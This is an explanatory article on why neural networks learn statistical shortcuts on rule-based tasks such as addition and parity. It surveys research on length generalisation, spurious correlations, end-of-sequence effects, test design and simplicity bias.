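# Why neural networks learn statistical shortcuts on rule-based tasks, and how tests on longer inputs expose them

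## Rules, statistical clues and tests outside the training data

In a rule-based task, one exact procedure determines the correct answer for every input. Examples include long addition, sorting a list, deducing a conclusion from stated premises, and finding the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones). A neural network can learn such a task from worked examples, but it often learns a shortcut instead, a different computation that gives right answers on inputs that resemble the training examples and wrong answers elsewhere. Longer inputs often expose shortcuts, because the procedure for adding two numbers stays the same however many digits they have, while a shortcut may depend on the lengths that occurred in training. A network that stays correct on inputs longer than any in its training data has achieved length generalisation.

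In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers of up to five digits each. The first number always came from a fixed set of about 5,000 values, so most five-digit sums never occurred in training. Every network still scored 100% on new sums of up to five digits. The schoolbook procedure uses the same steps for the twentieth column as for the second, but on 20-digit numbers the best network scored 21.3%, and several scored 0%.

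These networks were transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Jelassi and colleagues used fifteen: the ten digits, four signs for operations and a filler that pads short numbers to a common length. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position gather information from the others by computing a weight for each pair of positions and adding up the vectors in proportion to the weights. Attention of this kind ignores order, so the network needs a position encoding to distinguish 12 from 21. An absolute encoding adds to each token's vector a second vector for its place in the sequence, while a relative encoding marks the distance between two tokens.

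The results of this experiment depended mostly on the choice of encoding. With absolute encodings, no network got beyond 3.1% on six-digit numbers, and all scored 0% from ten digits on. The best networks with relative encodings reached 99.9% at ten digits and 98.3% at fifteen before collapsing at twenty. Jelassi and colleagues explain that a network with absolute encodings has to learn addition separately for each place, and in training the sixth place never held a digit. Other researchers have since used better encodings to reach much greater lengths. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) surveys the field and reports an extension from 20 digits in training to 100 in tests. A network can therefore fail on longer inputs because part of it had no training, even when the data contain no misleading clue.

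### What training minimises

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct symbol, averaged over the training examples. A probability of 0.9 for the correct digit gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each parameter and moves all of them a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, replacing the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Training repeats this step thousands of times. The seed of a training run determines the random starting values of the parameters and the random order of the examples.

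This procedure never refers to the rule. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so two functions with the same outputs there have the same loss. If the training numbers have up to five digits, a + b fits them. So does (a mod 100,000) + (b mod 100,000), which adds only the last five digits of each number. For 1,234,567 and 7,654,321, however, ordinary addition gives 8,888,888 and the truncated version gives 88,888. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) describes transformers that learned this kind of truncated addition. They used absolute encodings and were trained on sums of four-digit numbers, five-digit numbers or both. They failed on longer numbers because they added only the last digits, up to the training length.

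Trained networks are usually tested on in-distribution inputs, which are new examples drawn the same way as the training examples. This gives a sound estimate of performance on further inputs of that kind, but it cannot distinguish addition from truncated addition, even if the test uses a million five-digit sums instead of a hundred. Distinguishing them requires out-of-distribution inputs, which are drawn differently, in this case with six digits or more.

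D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They write the expected loss of a predictor f on the training distribution P as R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y its correct answer and ℓ the loss on one example. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same low value of R. Some of these predictors may behave well outside P and others badly, and the procedure cannot distinguish between them. To test whether this happens in practice, the group retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Scores on the ordinary test stayed about the same across runs, while scores on tests of particular behaviours varied.

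A cleaner demonstration uses an artificial language in which every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. A prompt such as bbaab already breaks the rule about order, but a network can still complete it so that the counts match, for instance by adding one a. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) calls this rule extrapolation. In *Position* (2024), an ordinarily trained transformer made the counts match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. This was better than chance, so ordinary training favoured some of the functions that fit the data over others. Two other transformers were trained with an extra loss term that steered one towards matching the counts and the other away from it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely on the prompts that broke the order rule. The parity experiment with a planted clue, described later, examines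 where such preferences come from.

### Animals and their backgrounds

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the answer that holds in the training data but is not part of what makes the answer right. In the stock example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network can do well at labelling them by detecting grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial classifier correctly labelled a cow on a pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the classifier's top labels included water and seashore but not cow.

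A few pictures are only anecdotal evidence, but the same paper also reports error rates on images from fixed wildlife cameras at twenty places in the American Southwest. A classifier trained at ten of them mislabelled 19% of new animal pictures from those ten and 41% of pictures from the other places, although the species were the same. Beery and colleagues then cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background. Error fell to 8% at the familiar places and 20% at the new ones. It was still more than twice as high at the new places, so background can hardly be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also change with the place.

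*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many such cases and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore sort the images by shape, by counting white pixels or by location. This one used location, so its accuracy fell to guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

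Some authors define a shortcut more narrowly, as a decision based on a spurious correlation. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) quotes that definition and describes a graph-search task that fits it poorly, because the network's shortcut uses relevant features in the wrong way. For rule-based tasks, it works better to define a shortcut broadly, as any learned computation that gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the rule. This definition includes truncated addition, which involves no spurious correlation.

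### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of a small sample, by where the errors appear. Both kinds of network are right on their training examples. An overfitted network fails on new examples from the same source, while a network that has learned a shortcut fails only when the source changes.

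Larger samples remove accidental clues but not clues that are present in the source itself. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with a yes-or-no answer and takes either value half the time. It will match the answer in all of ten examples with probability 1 in 1,024, and in all of a hundred practically never. But if a feature matches the answer 95% of the time in the source, it will match about 95% of the time in a thousand examples or a billion, and the larger sample only makes the link more reliable. The exceptions add to the loss of a network that follows the clue, but their share stays at about 5%. If the clue always matches, as five-digit length does in the addition data, there are no exceptions to add to the loss.

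Evidence from large image models supports this, with reservations. OpenAI trained its model CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports its results on *Waterbirds*, a set of pictures of birds on matching and conflicting backgrounds. CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land. A modified model trained on 12 million pairs depended less on the background. CLIP's accuracy also drops on CounterAnimal, a collection of animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass, described in *SwordBench* (2026). But *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces much of that drop to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species, so a fall in accuracy does not always prove that a model relied on the suspected clue.

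Models that answer questions about images are trained on still broader data, and Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested them for spurious correlations in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where the error had a plausible misleading feature, such as an umbrella in sunshine that prompts the answer "rainy". They then generated pictures with and without the feature and kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. On the 124 remaining questions, fifteen models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from random guessing. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly a result of selecting questions that had misled models. The results show that broad training data has not removed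 such errors, but not that they are common, since only 124 of the original 55,911 questions remained. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats links between objects and backgrounds as an open problem.

A different kind of data had more effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, which means they continued its training on a smaller, chosen set, in this case pictures in which the clue pointed to the wrong answer. The model's accuracy on misleading features that were absent from this set rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though its accuracy on ordinary questions fell somewhat.

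### What an exact rule changes

Statistical clues are legitimate evidence in much of perception and language. A blurred white shape on snow is probably an Arctic animal. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) say that a network judging whether a review is favourable should learn to associate the word "happy" with approval. They argue that logical deduction is different because its rules never depend on such patterns, even though every natural set of deduction problems contains them.

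Rule-based tasks have exact answers, and researchers usually score them by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. Since the statistical clue is not part of the rule, the two disagree on some inputs, and a network that follows the clue gets those inputs wrong. A test that contains few or none of these inputs can miss the error.

An exact rule also leaves fewer possible causes for a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data, where the clue carries information that the network cannot get in any other way. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that no photograph shows, and a network that ignored the ink would then score worse on data of the same kind. This conflict cannot arise in addition or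 parity if the answers in the training data are correct, because the input determines the answer completely and a network that carries out the rule already has the lowest possible loss. If training still ends in a shortcut, either the shortcut fits the training distribution as well as the rule does, as truncated addition does, or training stopped before reaching a better solution.

### From small networks to language models

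The later cases include language models that millions of people use. Unlike the networks of Jelassi and colleagues, which produced all digits of a sum at once, a language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Generating token by token does not by itself solve the problem with longer inputs. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small network of this type trained on sums of up to three digits struggled with four digits.

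Before being given a particular task, such a model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Jelassi and colleagues remark that numbers of fifteen digits or more almost never appear in print. A 20-digit sum is therefore probably out of distribution for a pretrained model as well, although outsiders can seldom inspect the training data to check. Many current models also write intermediate steps, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, before giving the answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can carry out a long procedure as a series of short ones.

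Researchers disagree about whether the models carry out such procedures faithfully. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish plain failure on a task from performance that looks adequate but breaks down when the input changes slightly. They also report that several researchers think next-token training favours completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning. Yet models have also achieved results that few people expected a short time ago. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an open research problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026, but still calls the science far from settled. The model could not have solved an open problem by recalling a known answer, but a single problem is only weak evidence about whether the same model would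 carry out a fixed procedure correctly at every length.

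## How a test on longer inputs is designed

To find out whether a network follows a rule at every length, researchers train it on short inputs, test it on longer ones and plot its accuracy against length. The details of the test determine what this curve can show. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. Its main task is adding two binary numbers of equal length. For 1011 + 0110 (11 + 6 in decimal), the network has to produce 10001 and then an end symbol, a token that marks the answer as complete.

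### From training lengths to a curve

Kuo and colleagues trained on numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tested at lengths from 20 to 60 digits, in steps of five. Testing at several lengths matters because a network can stay accurate as inputs get longer and then fail suddenly. The best addition network of Jelassi and colleagues, for example, would have passed a test at 15 digits and failed one at 20.

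The test inputs should differ from the training inputs only in length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) met this requirement with a counting task, in which a network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to count from one to the other. Their training sequences contained at most 50 numbers, but the end points came from the whole range between 0 and 155. Every number therefore appeared in training. An unfamiliar symbol could not have caused a failure on a count of 100 numbers, and the network made almost no errors at that length.

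The numbers must also be drawn carefully. If a researcher picks whole numbers at random between 0 and 99,999, 90% of them have five digits and only 0.01% have one. Picking the length at random first, and then the digits, gives each length an equal share. Test inputs must also be absent from the training data. This is harder to ensure for short inputs because there are only 1,024 pairs of five-digit binary strings, compared with about a trillion pairs of 20-digit ones.

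Kuo and colleagues score by exact match and count the end symbol as part of the answer. This standard becomes stricter as outputs get longer, even if the network is just as accurate on each symbol. A network that gets each symbol right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will get 80% of 22-symbol outputs entirely right but only 54% of 62-symbol outputs. On tasks with short answers, exact match can be too lenient, because guessing alone gets some answers right, including half of them on parity. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) therefore rescales accuracy so that 0 stands for chance, which makes answers with 2 possible values comparable to answers with 100. On sequences twice as long as any in training, a model trained on final answers alone never scored above 0.04 on this scale, whether the training sequences all had one length, had mixed lengths or grew from short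 to long.

The test also needs more than one training run, because networks that differ only in their seed can learn different solutions. Kuo and colleagues trained 32 networks on addition and 18 on each of three other tasks. A seed sets both the starting values and the data order, so to separate their effects, they also trained some networks with the same starting values and different data orders, and others with different starting values and the same data order. Their plots show a thin line for each run, a thick line for the average and a dashed line for the best run at each length. The thin lines are needed because an average of 50% can mean that every network solves half the sums, or that half the networks solve all of them and the rest solve none. The section on small addition networks covers how much results on addition differ between seeds.

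A looped transformer sends its input through the same few layers repeatedly, so the tester has to decide after how many rounds to read off the answer. Kuo and colleagues report two scores, and this part of their protocol applies widely. For the first score, they use the correct answer to help choose the best round, and for the second, they use a rule fixed beforehand. A high first score shows that a right answer turns up somewhere in the computation, but only the second score measures what a user would get.

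### A network that looks two columns to the right

A calculation shows how much such a curve can reveal. Suppose a network adds each column of decimal digits correctly but uses only the two columns to the right to determine whether a carry arrives. If both columns sum to 9, the carry depends on digits further to the right, and the network adds none. For 1,445 + 2,556 it gives 3,001 instead of 4,001, because the carry from the units should pass through the tens and hundreds into the thousands, where the network omits it.

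Two random digits form 100 equally likely pairs, of which 10 sum to exactly 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more. A new error occurs when a column that sums to 10 or more has two columns that sum to 9 directly to its left. This pattern has probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. It can start at n − 2 places in a sum of two n-digit numbers, so the probability of a fully correct answer is about (1 − 0.0045)ⁿ⁻².

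The table compares this network with one that uses five columns instead of two, and with another that applies the rule over any distance but makes a random error in 0.45% of columns.

| Test sums | Two columns | Five columns | Random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random digits | 98.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 20 random digits | 92% | 99.99% | 91% |
| 100 random digits | 64% | 99.96% | 64% |
| 20 digits, with a carry that has to travel six columns | 0% | 0% | 91% |

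Increasing the length exposes the faulty rule slowly, because it only adds more places where a rare pattern can occur. A test of 100 random sums of five-digit numbers has about a one in four chance of producing no errors. The five-column network would make less than one error on average across 1,000 random sums of 100-digit numbers, so it would pass an ordinary length test, even though a single well-chosen sum would expose it.

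An adversarial test set consists of inputs chosen so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Somebody has to suspect the shortcut before building the set. Random longer inputs complement this method because they require no such guess and can reveal faults that nobody had thought of.

The number base also matters. In binary, a column passes a carry on whenever its two digits differ, which happens half the time, and it produces a carry a quarter of the time. The two-column network would then get 1 in 16 digits wrong and only about 28% of 19-digit sums right. Errors this frequent would add a lot to the loss, so training on such sums would probably remove the fault. In decimal, the same fault adds little to the loss, especially if the training numbers are short.

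The example is close to a real case. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums and then worked out its method. The network writes the leading digit first, so it cannot start with the units and pass carries along as people do on paper. For a middle digit of the answer, one part of its attention layer adds the two digits in that column. A second part detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to 9, and a third detects whether the column after that produces a carry. Replacing the first part's output with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from about 0.05 to 3.7, which confirms its role. Quirke and Barez did not test how the network combines the three results.

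This method can resolve carries across only two columns. The loss was low on sums such as 45 + 55 and high on sums such as 445 + 555, where the carry from the units has to reach the thousands. The limit is specific to this small network. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes later networks, trained on sums of 5 to 13 digits, that resolve carries across many columns. Changing only the deciding carry inside one of these networks changed only the answer digit that depended on it.

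### Four causes of a falling curve

In the table, the network with the faulty rule and the network with random slips have almost the same accuracy on random sums, so quite different faults can produce a falling accuracy curve. Four such faults recur in the literature, and each needs its own check.

**A clue tied to the answer.** The network may rely on a spurious correlation between a clue and the answer that weakens or disappears in longer inputs. A test for this keeps the length within the training range and either removes the clue or makes it point to the wrong answer. If accuracy still falls, greater length was not the problem. The altered inputs must remain ordinary in other respects, or the network may fail because they are unfamiliar. The parity experiment in the next section uses a planted clue for this purpose, and the variable-assignment study described later shuffles the order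 of the operations.

**A rule applied over too short a range.** Here the check is to hold the length constant and vary the distance over which information has to travel. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, did this with sums of two three-digit numbers. They suspected that language models look only one column ahead for a carry, and they built five sets of 100 sums each:

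- no carry anywhere, and tens that do not sum to 9
- a carry from the units that stops at the tens
- a carry from the units that passes through tens summing to 9
- a carry that starts in the tens
- no carry anywhere, but tens that sum to 9

Two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, had trouble with the first digit of the answer only in the third and fifth sets, where the tens digits alone do not determine the carry. The fifth set serves as a control because it contains no carries, so difficulty with carrying itself cannot explain the errors there.

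Average accuracy would have been much weaker evidence. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this limit should get the first digit right in 97.4% of random sums, but they treat the 19 possible sums of a column as equally likely. With uniformly random digits, a column sums to 9 one time in ten, and the prediction falls to 95%. The measured accuracies, 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral, are close to both predictions, so they could hardly have shown whether the models have this limit.

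It also helps to count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a hundred networks were trained to judge, without intermediate steps, whether a relation held between two items up to five steps apart. They then rejected nearly every true relation between items farther apart. On a test with equal numbers of true and false relations, a network that always answers "no" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses, but the rate of wrong rejections distinguishes them.

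A network that has learned the rule may still fail on longer inputs because they involve positions or output lengths that never occurred in training. For example, it may have no trained parameters for the twentieth place, as with the absolute encodings of Jelassi and colleagues. One check for untrained positions is to write a short sum in a long format, such as two five-digit numbers with fifteen zeros in front of each. The sum is no harder, so a failure suggests that the positions are the cause. Another check is to give the later positions some training without lengthening the problems. Zhou and colleagues did this in their counting experiment by packing several short sequences into each training input, which filled positions far beyond the length of any one sequence. Output length needs separate checks, described below.

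A network may follow the rule and still make occasional, independent random errors, which add up as inputs get longer. Zhou and colleagues expect some decline with length even from a network that has learned nearly the right procedure, because training is noisy and computers store numbers with limited precision. To test this explanation, researchers can estimate the error rate per digit on short inputs and calculate the accuracy it implies at longer lengths. For the best network of Jelassi and colleagues, the accuracy at 15 digits implies about 97.7% at 20 digits. Accuracy actually collapsed at 20 digits, which rules out a constant error rate.

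A curve that does match the calculation proves less, since the two-column network would match it too. Telling random slips from a faulty rule then requires looking at the errors themselves. Random slips should fall on all kinds of sums and columns, while a faulty rule produces errors under particular conditions. Jelassi and colleagues examined the wrong answers to 20-digit sums and found only a few wrong digits in each, mostly in the first two places. Almost all the failures involved at least three carries, at least two of them in a row. Nearly every pair of random 20-digit numbers meets both conditions, so the pattern is evidence of a problem with carries only if it is more common among the wrong answers than among the right ones.

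A network can suffer from several of these faults together, so a positive result on one check does not make the others unnecessary.

### Learning when to stop

Exact match also tests whether a network ends its output at the right point. A network that writes one token at a time has to produce an end symbol to stop, and in training that symbol appeared only after short outputs. The network may therefore stop too early on a longer answer, even if it could have continued correctly.

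Newman and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated the skill of producing the right content from the skill of stopping at the right place. They trained pairs of networks on the same data, one with end-of-sequence (EOS) symbols and one without. In the test, they blocked the EOS symbol, let both networks write past the correct length, and cut the output at that length, so the score depended only on the content.

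One of the tasks Newman and colleagues used was SCAN, an artificial language of commands in which the input "walk left twice" requires the output "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". In one experiment, a transformer trained on outputs of up to 36 actions scored 0% on longer ones under ordinary exact match. When they prevented the same network from producing the end symbol, it scored 100%, which showed that its only error had been stopping too soon.

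The effect was less clear with a training limit of 22 actions, where the transformer rose from 0% to 53%. About 80% of the test commands in that version followed a pattern that never occurred in training, so output length was only part of the difficulty. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running internal state, rose only from 16% to 18%, but it reached 61% when trained without end symbols. Learning to predict the end had therefore also damaged the LSTM's ability to produce the content.

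Newman and colleagues found a possible reason in a second task, in which they trained LSTMs on strings of nested brackets and tested them on strings about ten times as long. With a maximum nesting depth of six, the network trained with end symbols scored 0.68 for choosing the right closing bracket, and the one trained without them scored 0.98. The first network's internal states shifted steadily with the position in the string, in effect counting towards the expected end. Past the length of the longest training string, the states moved outside the region they had occupied in training, and the network chose brackets less accurately. Leaving out the end symbol helped less consistently in translation from German to English.

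Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, studied still simpler tasks on strings of a's and b's: copying the string, swapping the two letters and reversing the order. They trained very small transformers on strings of either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters. Exact match fell almost to zero as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. To see why, they recorded separately whether each output was too short, whether it was too long and whether it was correct as far as it went. In copying and swapping, most failed outputs were correct up to where they stopped.

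One variant tested whether the end symbol itself caused the errors. Zavoral and colleagues padded every output to 70 symbols with a c followed by d's, so that the c marked the end of the answer well before the end symbol. The networks then wrote the c too early. They had learned how long an answer should be, regardless of which symbol marked its end. They had also learned the usual amount of padding. A ten-letter answer needs 60 padding symbols, but the training examples had contained at most 39, and the networks often stopped short of 70 symbols even though every training output had exactly that length.

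On reversal, by contrast, the outputs for longer strings were wrong from the beginning, and the networks failed on shorter strings too. This result is weak evidence about the effect of length, because these networks had one layer and reversal may need at least two.

Later work finds the same tendency in networks that write out intermediate steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to transform strings of exactly four letters, for example by moving each letter 13 places through the alphabet. The models did very well on four letters but failed on both three and five. In examples of their output, they added or dropped letters to reach four. Training on a single length is an extreme case, since the data never shows that length can vary. The direction of the error also depends on the data. *The Devil is in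 the EOS* (2025) cites translation systems that stop too early and image-captioning models that, after training on long captions, keep writing when there is nothing left to describe.

A test on longer inputs should report two numbers besides exact match: the share of outputs that are correct up to the point where they stop, and the accuracy when the network is prevented from producing the end symbol. If these stay high while exact match falls sharply, the network has probably not lost the rule.

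### Overfitting to the training lengths

Variš and Bojar described length-based overfitting in 2021. They found that translation networks lengthen or shorten their output to fit the range of lengths in the training data. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this does not show up when the test data comes from the same distribution as the training data.

The amount of training affects this kind of overfitting. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters on stretches of text about 2,000 tokens long and repeatedly tested them on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000. Under the usual training settings, performance on the longer stretches peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Those settings include weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Without it, the peak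 came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on a benchmark of long-text tasks, but the score still fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training.

Dropout, which sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero during training, reduced the decline. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a larger model further with dropout, on stretches of 4,000 tokens, and it could then find a planted item in texts 64 times as long. They had also restricted part of that model's attention to nearby tokens, so dropout alone does not explain the result. The problem affects recurrent models as well as transformers. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports that a recurrent model called Mamba-2 handled longer texts until its training reached at least 7.5 times a standard recommended amount.

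These experiments used ordinary text, where no exact rule determines the next word, so their results may not carry over to arithmetic. In the string tasks of Zavoral and colleagues, the ability to copy strings shorter than those in training mostly appeared after accuracy on the training lengths had levelled off, but the tendency to stop the filler too early grew worse in the later stages. A single test at the end of training would have missed both changes, so a good protocol repeats the length test at several points during training. It also needs separate lengths for choosing when to stop training. If researchers select the version of a network that does best on 60-digit sums, its score on those sums will overstate how well it handles lengths not used in the selection.

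## Parity with a planted clue: why training settles on a shortcut

In most data sets, nobody knows beforehand which clues correlate with the answers. Chou and Hoang avoided this problem in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) by planting a clue. Their networks receive five whole numbers between 0 and 19 and must determine whether the sum is even or odd. The clue is the parity of the largest number. For 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2, the sum is 33, which is odd, but the largest number is even, so the clue gives the wrong answer. If the 3 becomes a 4, the sum is 34 and the clue is right.

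Chou and Hoang varied r, the share of training examples in which the clue and the answer agree. At r = 0.5 the clue carries no information. At r = 0.9 a network can get 90% of the training examples right from the largest number alone. The training set has 16,384 examples, and each of the two test sets has 2,048. The clue and the answer always agree in one test set and always disagree in the other, the adversarial set. On the adversarial set, a network that follows the clue scores 0%, a network that guesses scores about 50%, and a network that has learned the rule scores 100%. Every input contains five numbers, so longer inputs cannot cause a failure here.

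Chou and Hoang trained transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side) per layer. They trained each design with 30 seeds for 15,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They measured adversarial accuracy every 100 epochs and counted a run as a success if it ever reached 100%. A network that always gave the opposite of the clue would also meet this criterion, so the other test set is needed as a check. The two-layer networks trained at r = 0.9 still averaged about 99% on that set at the end of training.

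### How hard the clue and the rule pull

Suppose that a network uses only the clue and assigns probability q to the answer it indicates. At r = 0.9, the average cross-entropy loss is

L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where it equals 0.325, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Raising q further would slightly reduce the total loss on examples where the clue agrees with the label, but increase it by more on the others.

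With cross-entropy, each example pulls the output towards its correct answer with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. At q = 0.9, p is 0.9 for an example that agrees with the clue and 0.1 for a contrary one, so a contrary example pulls with a force of 0.9, nine times as hard as an agreeing one. But agreeing examples are nine times as common, so the two groups contribute equally: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the agreeing group and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from the contrary group. These forces point in opposite directions along the clue and cancel, so they produce no net change in how much the network relies on it.

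If the network also had a ready-made signal for the parity of the sum, every example would pull this signal in the same direction, so the two contributions would add up to 0.18. At the start of training, when p is 0.5 for every example, the pull towards the rule would be 0.5 and the pull towards the clue 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. So if both signals were equally ready for use, training would favour the rule from the first step.

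An untrained network, however, has no such signal and must build it from parts that are of little use on their own. The largest number and the sum have the same parity exactly when the other four numbers have an even sum. To tell when the clue is wrong, the network must either compute the parity of those four numbers, which is almost as hard as the original task, or memorise individual exceptions.

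### Why easily computed features come first

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to use easily computed features first. This is called simplicity bias, and several researchers have proposed it as a reason large networks work well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* how extreme it can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature needs one piece if all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative ones on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

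Shah and colleagues built data with one simple coordinate and many banded ones, each of which was enough for a perfect score. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the answer. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded ones made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% when trained without the simple coordinate.

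Another of their experiments is more like parity with a planted clue. In it, the simple coordinate gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while each of the banded ones was always right. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone and scored about 95% on new examples. On the training examples they scored between 98% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions.

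Networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or a truck likewise used only the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later reported that a method based on a network's strongest components gets it to use the photograph too, so networks need not ignore the harder feature entirely.

Simplicity can also refer to the order in which networks learn statistics. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn the averages of each class first, then correlations between pairs of variables, and more complex patterns later. The parity of a sum would come very late in this order, because without a clue it can be detected only from all five numbers together. The paper cautions that networks may instead learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns may happen to be frequent.

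*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is the probability that it indicates the correct answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. At r = 0.9, the predictivity of the planted clue is 0.9 and that of the sum's parity is 1. But the clue is more available, because the network only has to find one number instead of combining five.

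Hermann and colleagues varied both properties in artificial data. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before mixing it into the input. In one experiment, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%, but the shortcut feature was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

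Work from 2026 has refined this picture. For a simple linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the condition under which the clue dominates as

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀,

where βₛ is the strength of the clue, β꜀ the strength of the real feature, and α the share of examples in which the clue agrees with the answer. At α = 0.9, the clue has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the real feature, which is the ratio between the initial pulls of 0.5 and 0.4 calculated above. Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a higher availability for the same kind of clue when it correlated more closely with the answer.

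The optimiser, the method that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also affect whether a network learns a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, which makes a network learn different features at more similar rates. On images of digits with a misleading pixel added, gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias then favoured the digit, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

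Learning the clue also slows the learning of other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed a theory of it for cross-entropy loss in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). As the network becomes more confident of the right answer for an example, that example contributes a smaller gradient, regardless of which feature produced the confidence. In Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest demonstration, shifting the data points slightly let a straight line separate the two classes. A network with 500 hidden units then ignored one of the two useful coordinates, even with longer training.

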